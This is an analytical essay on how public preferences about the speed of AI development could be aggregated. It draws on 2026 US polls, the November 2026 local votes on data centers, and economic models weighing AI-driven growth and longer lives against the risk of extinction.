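Suppose someone has $50,000. They rate being dead at 0 and being alive with wealth $w$ at $1 - 10{,}000/w$, so more money always helps but can never raise the rating above 1. Their current rating is 0.8. If faster AI would add a probability $p$ of dying, the most they would pay to avoid it, $P$, and the least they would accept to put up with it, $A$, satisfy:

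$$1 - \frac{10{,}000}{50{,}000 - P} = 0.8(1-p) \qquad\qquad (1-p)\left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{50{,}000 + A}\right) = 0.8$$

| Added risk of death | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,923 | $2,105 |
| 10% | $14,286 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $22,222 | No amount is enough |

At a risk of 20%, the person's average rating stays below 0.8 however wealthy they become, so no payment makes the risk worth taking. If even one of the hundred people is in this position, the mean willingness to accept is infinite, and that person in effect has a veto. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half refuse every offer.

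If the eight people with strong preferences for the present pace stand to lose money, however, they would pay about $1,000 to avoid a $1,000 loss and accept about $1,000 to bear it. Giving the public the right to decide therefore raises the value of slowing down much more than it changes the value of speed. In the first example, the 64 would pay $100 each, but they would have to demand only $147 each for their total to exceed the other side's $9,400. Whether anyone would actually make such payments is a separate question.

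People disagree about who holds the right. A factory usually needs permission to put dangerous chemicals into a town's water, and supporters of a slowdown can argue that an AI company likewise needs consent before exposing people to risk. Opponents can reply that people are normally free to do research and sell software unless someone shows that it causes harm. Some polling supports the first view. Adults in the Bryson Gillette survey ranked technology companies fourth among those who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. But in the Fox News poll the technology industry was the most common choice to oversee AI, with 28%, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress. An analyst who can't settle the matter can calculate the totals under each view. If both totals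 favour the same policy, the question of rights doesn't affect the answer.

### When no option beats all the others

The choice of options also determines whether a majority winner exists. In the earlier example with a halt, half pace and the present pace, every option lost to another when all 36 supporters of the present pace ranked half pace last, because they wanted either a full race or a full stop. But a halt beats half pace only if at least 31 of the 36 rank half pace last.

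The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that few people consider mandatory standards the worst of the three options it offered. Only 8% preferred no regulation to standards, so at most 8% can have ranked standards below both no regulation and a ban. Counting every undecided respondent would raise that limit to 22%. Standards beat both alternatives, so they are the majority winner of the three. But standards need not slow development much, and a strict half-speed limit might have more opponents on both sides.

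The institute's respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, whereas the hundred people in the example preferred the present pace to a halt by 80 to 20. An official who offered real voters only a ban or no regulation might end up with the ban, even though about two-thirds of them would rather have standards.

Adding up valuations can't go round in a circle, because each option has a single total. Votes can, and the risk grows when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose the hundred people must decide both whether to slow AI and whether to regulate it through national laws or an international treaty:

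- 35 want a slowdown and a treaty.
- 33 want a slowdown and national laws, and care more about the laws being national.
- 32 want the present pace and a treaty, and care more about the pace.

A slowdown by treaty beats a slowdown by national law, 67 to 33. A slowdown by national law beats the present pace under national law, 68 to 32. But the present pace under national law beats a slowdown by treaty, 65 to 35, because it gives the second and third groups each what they care about most. Every combination loses to another, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

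Lundgren and Tallberg's results are partly reassuring about this. The 12-point gap between safety and innovation was about four times the gap on who writes the rules or on whether the rules are national or international. If most people care mainly about safety, the other issues will rarely change their vote. But a small average gap can mean either that nobody cares much about an issue or that two large groups care a lot and want opposite things. American respondents had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and the average can't show which of these is the reason. Two large opposing groups would make circular votes more likely.

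Legislatures often avoid the problem by voting on one issue at a time. If the hundred people did this, they would choose a slowdown by 68 to 32 and a treaty by 67 to 33, but 65 of them would prefer the present pace under national laws to that combination.

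## What the majority wants: polls and local ballots

Three polling organisations asked Americans in 2026 whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and each time a clear majority said too fast. The latest is the AP-NORC poll, whose results the hundred people resemble. NORC interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the share who think the pace is about right at a quarter, whereas the Los Angeles Times gave 27%.

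Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives the results of a February survey. YouGov asked about pace in early May for *The Economist*, and again three weeks later in a poll covered by its *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026). The last column of this table is whatever remains of 100%.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
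|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 25–27% | 8% | 1–3% |

The median respondent to each of these polls thinks AI is developing too fast. In Pew's survey, this would hold even if everyone who was unsure thought AI was developing too slowly, because the 63% who said too fast are more than half of the whole sample. The margins of error are too small to change this result.

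A change in the question's format probably explains most of the six-point drop in YouGov's figure over three weeks. In the early May poll, the three answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. In the later poll, 12% chose none of the three, and 74% of those who did choose one thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Poll results differ much more on the share of people who think AI is moving too slowly, which is 1% or 2% in three of the polls and 8% in the fourth. This difference doesn't affect the median, but it can change the mean a lot. In the earlier example, where 8 of the hundred people wanted to triple the pace, the mean favourite speed was 0.84. If only 2 wanted to triple it and the other 6 were content with the present pace, the mean would fall to 0.72 and the median would stay at 0.5.

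### Parties, age groups and other countries

Most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but polls differ on how far apart the parties are. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said so. Three weeks later the figures were 71%, 59% and 66%. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 22 points, compared with 9 and then 5 in the YouGov polls.

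President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have moved some Republicans by September. The polls may also differ because NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while YouGov's panel is opt-in. If about a third of NORC's respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans would be roughly five points, so the median Republican could be on either side of the question. Although the general electorate is not evenly divided on this issue, a candidate in a Republican primary might therefore face voters who are.

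The two parties are closer on what the government should aim for. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differ more on the environment and on competition with other countries.

The results by age are harder to interpret because the polls conflict. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the AP-NORC data show more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of those aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and compared with 39% of all adults.

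Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones, so the median voter may be a little more cautious than the median adult if YouGov is right, and a little less cautious if AP-NORC is. Only a very large effect would move the median to a different answer.

These polls cover only the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment did not include a question about pace, so it doesn't show what the median voter wants in other countries.

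### From "too fast" to a preferred speed

People who say AI is moving too fast might want to slow it by 5% or stop it altogether. If the present pace is 1, the polls imply only that the median preferred pace is at least 0 but less than 1.

Suppose 100 people are lined up by the speed of AI development they prefer, slowest first, starting with the 64 who think AI is moving too fast. The median depends on the 50th and 51st people, who are near the milder end of the 64. If 49 of the 64 wanted a complete halt and the other 15 wanted a speed of 0.95, the median would be 0.95. If two of those 15 switched to wanting a halt, the median would drop to 0. A poll asking whether AI is moving too fast would find 64% in both cases.

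Other answers suggest that many people who say "too fast" would settle for a modest slowdown. In YouGov's early May poll, 71% thought the pace too fast but only 51% were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, so at least 20% of Americans thought it too fast without being pessimistic. In the later poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, so at least 43% thought AI was advancing too quickly without holding that view. The middle respondent in Gallup's survey is among the 52% who believe AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

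The median voter may still want a strict limit on the most powerful systems. The median answer in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey was to wait for proof of safety before building superhuman AI, and a person can want that while being fairly relaxed about chatbots.

A similarly worded question can measure surprise at AI's pace instead of support for slowing it. In March, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Fifty-one percent said it was, 38% said about as fast as expected and 8% said not as fast. Someone who expected little from AI could be surprised by its progress and delighted with it, so the 51% is not a smaller estimate of the share who want a slowdown.

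### The data center votes of November 2026

A vote on a data center is a better test than a poll of what people would give up, because the result can deprive a town of jobs and tax revenue. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, which the National Law Review (2026) calls the largest such group to date. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the results for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, and found that voters took the side of limits in 40 of the 41, approving 27 measures and rejecting 13.

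| Measure | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | | |
| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
| Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules for previously unzoned areas | 2 | Ohio |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 | Ohio |
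| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| **Rejected** | | |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning land so that data centers could be built | 4 | Ohio |
| Permission to use city-owned land | 1 | Nevada |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Ohio |

Other trackers counted 45 measures, also with a single exception. The count of 41 overstates how many separate decisions voters made, because 21 of those measures were in Ohio, including four in the city of Wilmington, and nine of the 41 had no legal force.

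Many of the measures restrict the size of data centers instead of banning them. The most common approach, according to the National Law Review, was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That cap allows what the public thinks of as a normal data center and excludes the largest kind, known as hyperscale, though critics doubt that the number has a clear technical basis. The campus planned for Port Washington, Wisconsin, as part of OpenAI's Stargate project would need 1.3 gigawatts, 52 times the typical cap.

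The margins were wide. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 76% for an outright ban in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio. In Ottawa, Kansas, 71.85% approved a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to O'Shea Becker, in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71% voted against allowing data centers on city land, as reported by Heath, in *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*

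Two earlier votes in 2026 went the same way. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that Monterey Park voters passed the ban in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362. In April, Port Washington residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city offers tax incentives to large projects. Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026) quotes a resident who said she was for development that the community understands and supports.

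These results fit the polls closely. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 60% of Americans opposed building data centers in their community and 24% supported it, so 71% of those with an opinion were opposed. Quinnipiac's March figures for an AI data center were 65% and 24%, or 73% opposed among those with an opinion. The match seems to hold in Republican areas too. Heath notes that registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one in Boulder City. The same voters re-elected a mayor who had been open to a data center, so the issue did not decide their choice of candidate.

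Each of these votes shows only which of two options the majority preferred. The residents who wrote Ottawa's ordinance chose its ten-year term and 25-megawatt cap. The median voter there preferred that ban to no ban, but might have liked a five-year ban or a higher cap even more.

The towns that voted are also not typical of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a project and residents have objected. In Ottawa, residents collected signatures in response to a 300-acre proposal, then sued the city when it took no action on their petition. A statewide vote would give a more representative median, but a proposed one in Ohio did not qualify for the 2026 ballot.

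Winning a vote does not always stop a project. Residents of Adams County, Ohio, had been trying since early 2026 to pause construction of an Amazon data center, and on 3 November they won a vote for the power to zone the land. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) reports that the township's trustees then declined to act on a proposed one-year moratorium. Amazon's lawyers gave notice that the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules because it had already invested heavily in the site.

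### Harwood and Clarksville

The exception on 3 November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people where Applied Digital is building a data center. Voters there rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. The vote was about 325 to 105, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, a Romanian report based on *Business Insider*'s coverage.

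Mayor Blake Hankey denied that the vote was a referendum on data centers, because the rules would have covered any large business. They would not have affected the data center already under construction. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. One councilman feared that Applied Digital would respond by trying to detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. The organiser, Michael Swartz, blamed the ballot wording, which he said would have made even him vote no.

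Swartz's group collected 91 signatures in three days, though it needed only 40. On election day the measure received 105 votes, so most of its supporters had already signed the petition. A petition can show that some people care a lot about an issue, but not what the median voter wants.

Clarksville, Arkansas, became the second exception on 1 December, when residents approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, noted beforehand that the two Clarksville measures concerned financing and were not a direct vote on whether the data center would be built. He had counted 46 of 47 measures decided in favour of limits by mid-November, so adding Clarksville's two makes it 46 of 49.

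Two more towns were due to vote later in December. Hollis, Maine, had a 180-day moratorium on its ballot for the 8th, and Mandan, North Dakota, was to decide on the 15th whether to ban data centers that draw 25 megawatts or more.

In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun before the vote, so residents could expect the noise and the demand for power however they voted. The vote could still affect, among other things, how much the town would earn. Earlier construction does not explain every result, since voters in Adams County backed new restrictions while Amazon was already working there.

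### Why people vote against a data center

A vote against a data center may have little to do with AI. Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local AI data center which of three reasons applied to them, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include dislike of AI or its pace, so the poll did not measure how many people opposed the data center for that reason.

The local campaigns had similar themes. The stated aims of Monterey Park's measure were to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent higher utility rates. In Conneaut, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a measure against data centers, and an organiser there objected to building on viable farmland. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports his objection and an industry representative's point that not every data center supports AI. Most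 data center workload is cloud computing, though AI is the main reason for building new centers.

YouGov also found that 60% of Americans opposed building data centers in their own community, while 48% thought new ones were bad for the country. At least 12% therefore object to having one nearby without thinking that new ones harm the country.

Local votes are also only weakly connected to the pace of AI because a company refused by one town can try the next. Hankey said that if he had not signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital, the data center would almost certainly be in neighbouring Fargo, and Harwood would receive no tax from it. A resident who wants faster AI can therefore vote against a local data center and expect another town to take it, while one who wants slower AI can vote for it to bring the money to their own town, if they believe the company will build it somewhere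 anyway.

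## How tolerance for risk turns into a preferred pace

Some people would pay to slow AI down and others would pay to keep it going, partly because they differ in how much danger they would accept in return for a richer future. Economists can study this tradeoff with models in which AI raises incomes but might also kill everyone. In these models, small changes in a person's attitude to risk move their preferred amount of AI from about two years' worth to forty.

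### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the simplest of these models. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate $g$ and carries a probability $\delta$ that everybody dies. Society decides only how many years to use it. To keep the algebra short, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption for good.

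One more year of use is worthwhile if the extra growth outweighs the added chance of losing everything. Jones measures what people would lose by $v(c)$, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption $c$. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is currently about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. Society should stop using AI at the level of consumption $c^*$ where

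$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, AI development would stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long this takes depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. A person with a higher $\gamma$ is also more averse to risk. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is $v(c) = 7c - 1$ if $\gamma$ is 2. This reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today, which takes 4.5 years. If $\gamma$ is 1, $v(c) = 6 + \ln c$, which does not reach 10 until consumption is 55 times today's level, after 40 years.

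| $\gamma$ | Best duration of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The gap is this large because welfare has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is above 1. On the scale where a year of life today rates 6, a year with infinite consumption rates only 7 if $\gamma$ is 2, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of death. If $\gamma$ is 1, there is no ceiling, and a person would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a large enough fortune.

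Jones says he made up the 1% risk for illustration. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best duration is zero for all three values of $\gamma$, because $g/\delta$ is then 5 and a year of life is worth 6. Above a yearly risk of about 1.7%, people with very different attitudes to risk would all vote to stop.

### The median and mean of the hundred people's durations

Suppose that the 64 people who want to slow down have a $\gamma$ of 3, the 28 with a mild preference for the present pace have a $\gamma$ of 2, and the 8 with a strong preference have a $\gamma$ of 1. Duration stands in for pace here, since someone who wants 2.4 years of AI-driven growth would restrain AI much sooner than someone who wants 40. In the model each person's welfare rises up to their favourite duration and falls after it, so preferences are single-peaked and the median voter's 2.4 years wins. The mean is two and a half times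 as long:

$$\frac{64 \times 2.4 + 28 \times 4.5 + 8 \times 40}{100} \approx 6.0 \text{ years}$$

The mean was the best choice in the earlier example because squared losses are symmetric, but losses in Jones's model are not. The next table shows what each duration would be worth per year compared with not using AI. It assumes that everyone initially consumes $40,000 a year, and it converts welfare into dollars using the welfare each person would gain from an extra dollar today.

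| Years of AI use | Each of the 64 | Each of the 28 | Each of the 8 | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 (median) | $1,750 | $2,640 | $3,680 | $216,000 |
| 3.2 (best) | $1,600 | $3,050 | $4,840 | $226,000 |
| 6.0 (mean) | −$810 | $3,020 | $8,630 | $101,000 |
| 40 (the 8's favourite) | −$65,700 | −$52,800 | $28,100 | −$5,460,000 |

The best duration is about 3.2 years, so the majority's choice of 2.4 is only slightly too short. The mean is a worse choice than the median and gives up more than half of the possible gain. The best duration stays close to 2.4 because the 8 who prefer forty years gain only a little from each extra year, while each extra year exposes the other 92 to a risk they mind a great deal. For six years to be best, each of the 8 would have to count about nine times as much as anyone else.

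The first example, with 8 people at $1,000 and 64 at $100, therefore needs an explanation other than a taste for risk. In this version, the bold minority has less at stake per person than the cautious majority. Moving from 2.4 years to 40 is worth about $24,000 a year to each of the 8 and costs each of the 64 about $67,000.

### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model changes the result by letting AI reduce ordinary deaths. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and in return consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

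| $\gamma$ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because their value is not capped the way the value of extra money is. Even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk for someone with a $\gamma$ of 3 only from 1.9% to 2.6%. But a cautious person can weigh a lower chance of dying from cancer directly against a higher chance of dying from AI, since both are risks of death.

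In a vote on a one-time risk of 10%, the hundred people would reject the risk by 92 to 8 if AI brought only growth, but accept it unanimously if AI also halved the death rate. The median voter's beliefs about AI's effect on medicine could therefore decide the vote.

One weakness Jones points out is that the model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows. Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In one of Jones's calculations, with infinite consumption and a $\gamma$ of 3, that risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI brings no medical gains, but rises from 27% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, since all future generations would live longer too.

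### What a 1% risk of death is worth

When US government agencies write safety rules, they value a life at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applied this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth

$$1\% \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). It is possible to pay more than a year's income because the sum buys protection for all the decades a person has left. If the danger falls at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, the equivalent is 5 to 10% of income every year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he adds that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

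At $10 million a life, the $100 that each of the 64 would pay in the first example is the price of reducing the risk of death by only 1 in 100,000. If the 64 believed that a slowdown would reduce it by 1 in 1,000, each would pay $10,000, for a total of $640,000. The 8 would then have to value the present pace at nearly $80,000 each for the other side to match that total. If the 28 came to believe this too, they would change sides, because the $10,000 they would pay for safety is far more than the $50 they would pay for speed.

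These stakes are possible, but only surveys or people's behaviour can show whether anyone feels this strongly. The person with $50,000 in the earlier example would pay just $1,923 to avoid a 1% risk, because the numbers chosen for that example imply a value of about $200,000 for a life.

Also, a slowdown is worth $100,000 only if it removes the whole 1% risk. Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. In some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, he finds that the best amount is nothing. The value of a slowdown must likewise depend on how much it reduces the risk,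 which might be a lot if researchers use the time well and not at all if another country goes ahead.

The $10 million figure also applies to deaths that AI could prevent. If AI would halve a 1% yearly death rate, delaying it for a year would add half a percentage point to each person's chance of dying, a loss worth $50,000 per person. The delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to make up for that. People who expect cures soon could therefore want speed as intensely as others want caution, even if they own no shares in AI companies.

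### Age and illness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case that waiting costs lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful launch would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability $x$ of killing everybody then increases life expectancy if

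$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is the risk below which average life expectancy would rise, but this does not mean that people would or should accept such a gamble. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. His later models account for this by valuing each extra year less the more years a person has.

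The limit also varies with age. Suppose that a successful launch would leave everyone with 60 years to live. Someone who now expects to live 10 years would gain life expectancy at any risk up to 83%, while someone who expects to live 50 would gain only at risks below 17%.

Most people's choice is about when to launch, not whether. Suppose that a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%. Waiting raises the chance that the launch succeeds from 80% to 82%, but a person benefits only if they are still alive. Someone with a probability $m$ of dying during the year does better to wait if

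$$(1 - m) \times 82\% > 80\%$$

which requires $m$ to be below about 2.4%. (This ignores the value of the year itself, which is small next to centuries of extra life.) An American aged 80 has a chance of roughly 5% of dying within a year and should prefer an immediate launch. A 30-year-old, whose chance is well under 1%, should prefer to wait. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and secure.

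Polls give this prediction little support, since they disagree about whether older or younger Americans are more worried. Bostrom expects stated preferences to differ from narrow self-interest, because old people care about their grandchildren, and groups differ in how risky they think AI is. For example, in *full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up abhorrent, partly because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

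Bostrom's preferred pace also changes over time. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because he assumes safety research goes fastest once researchers can test the real system. Someone who agreed with him could tell a pollster that AI is not moving too fast and still vote for a pause later.

### Wealth and shares in AI companies

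Jones's first model implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, because a year of life is worth more to them relative to their consumption. With a $\gamma$ of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes $20,000 a year wants about 11.5 years of AI use, and someone who consumes $40,000 wants 4.5. Someone who consumes $80,000 wants none, because a year of their life is already worth 13 times their yearly consumption.

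Jones's model predicts that richer people will be more cautious about AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg find that they lean less towards safety. Their finding concerns the aims of regulation rather than the pace of development. Owning shares in AI companies, or having a job that AI is unlikely to take, could outweigh the caution that Jones's model predicts.

Owning AI shares affects how much a person cares more than it affects the duration they prefer. Suppose someone with a $\gamma$ of 2 who consumes $40,000 a year owns enough AI stock for their consumption to grow by 20% a year instead of 10%. Their preferred duration rises only from 4.5 years to 5.5, because they sooner reach the point where life is too valuable to risk. The value of that duration to them almost quadruples, from about $3,300 a year to $12,400. A survey of preferred speeds would show little difference between this shareholder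 and someone whose consumption grows by 10%, though the shareholder would pay far more for their preferred speed. In this model, people whose incomes AI would reduce want no AI use at all, however small the risk.

### Beliefs about the size of the risk

Beliefs about the danger can matter more than attitudes to risk. In Jones's first model, halving the yearly risk to 0.5% raises the best duration for a person with a $\gamma$ of 3 from 2.4 years to 5.7. That is longer than the 4.5 years preferred by a less risk-averse person, with a $\gamma$ of 2, who thinks the risk is 1%. Bostrom's delays also depend heavily on the initial risk. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends launching at once when the initial risk is 5%, waiting eight months when it is 20%, and waiting more than nine years when it is 50%.

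Expert estimates vary much more widely than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, ranging from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a global ban on advanced AI). Forecasters with strong track records put the probability at 0.38%. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

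At $10 million per life, removing a 0.01% risk of death is worth $1,000 and removing a 0.38% risk is worth $38,000. Removing a 10% risk would be worth $1 million, more than most people could pay. Disagreement about the size of the risk could therefore produce most of the skew in valuations, even if everyone had the same preferences. The source of the skew matters for judging a vote because evidence could narrow disagreement about the risk, but a person's tolerance for risk is not an error that anyone can correct.

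### Leaders who take the gamble

Growiec and Prettner also calculated how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all humanity should accept. The answer depends on a risk-aversion parameter that plays the same role as Jones's $\gamma$. If AI would raise growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the acceptable risk is 45% when the parameter is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. They argue that most estimates of how people behave put the parameter above 1.

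Their figures fall much faster than those of Jones, who accepts a 4.9% risk at a parameter of 2 with growth of 10%, because they put a much higher value on being alive. Their results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. With a parameter of 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6. His figure comes from the values that governments put on life, so it is the better guide to what people would pay, and the tolerable risk is probably higher than 0.001%.

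Growiec and Prettner doubt that anything like the median person's tolerance for risk will decide the matter. They expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to choose for everyone. Judging from these leaders' public appearances and careers, they consider them exceptionally willing to take existential risks. Humanity could then behave as if it were far less cautious than the median person, or even as if it enjoyed risk. As evidence, they mention that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have estimated the probability of catastrophe at about 10 to 25%, while their companies continued to develop AI.

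That behaviour fits a parameter of 1 in their model and would be reckless at 1.5. But Jones's results suggest an explanation that doesn't require such a high tolerance for risk, because even someone with a $\gamma$ of 3 should accept a risk of up to 26.5% if they expect AI to halve the death rate. Growiec and Prettner add that competition from other companies or countries may push leaders into the gamble. A leader who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway may think that stopping would barely reduce the danger. Nobody has measured these leaders' attitudes to risk directly, so we can't tell from their conduct which explanation is right.

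Being wrong about them would still do serious harm. If one of the 8 chose the duration for all hundred people, the group would get 40 years of AI use and a one-in-three chance of extinction. By the earlier calculation, each of the 8 would gain the equivalent of $28,100 a year and each of the 64 would lose $65,700.

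## Which side cares more

In the first example, the few people with very strong preferences all wanted to keep the present pace of AI development. This is plausible because founders and investors can make fortunes from fast development, while someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may rarely think about it. But people who fear for their jobs or their lives could feel at least as strongly. If the 8 people who would pay $1,000 each wanted a slowdown, total willingness to pay would be higher for a slowdown, which the majority also prefers.

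Votes, opinion scales, donations and the use of AI products all give some evidence of how strongly people feel. They don't all support the same conclusion, and most of them measure feelings about something other than the pace of AI development.

### How much AI mattered to voters

A national poll of about 80,000 voters in the November 2026 midterm elections asked how much AI data centers mattered to their choice. Twenty-three percent called them crucial, and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Of those who called them crucial, 66% voted for a Democratic House candidate and 31% for a Republican.

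Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a very different answer. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said in a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the election that AI came last among the options for what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results can be right. Voters can call any number of issues crucial when they rate each one separately, but they can name only one as their main reason, so an issue that comes second for everybody scores zero on the main-reason question.

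Voters do give high ratings to many issues at once. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues, while the economy ranked first with 84%. Ten issues scored at least as high as AI, so the average voter called at least five issues very important. If the 23% who called data centers crucial had each been choosing among five equally important issues, about 5% of all voters would have named data centers as their main reason. A small tendency to put the cost of living first would lower that to 1%.

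There is good reason to expect this tendency. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, argues that voters' main worry about them is higher electricity prices, so anger about data centers shows up in polls as anger about the cost of living. The same article cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) had asked registered voters to say in their own words which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% gave.

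| Poll (2026) | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National voter poll, November | Rate how much AI data centers mattered | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| Pew, September–October | Rate how important AI was | 44% very important |
| NBC News, October | Pick the country's most important issue | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | Pick what drove their vote | 1% AI |
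| Pew, July | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | AI below 4% |

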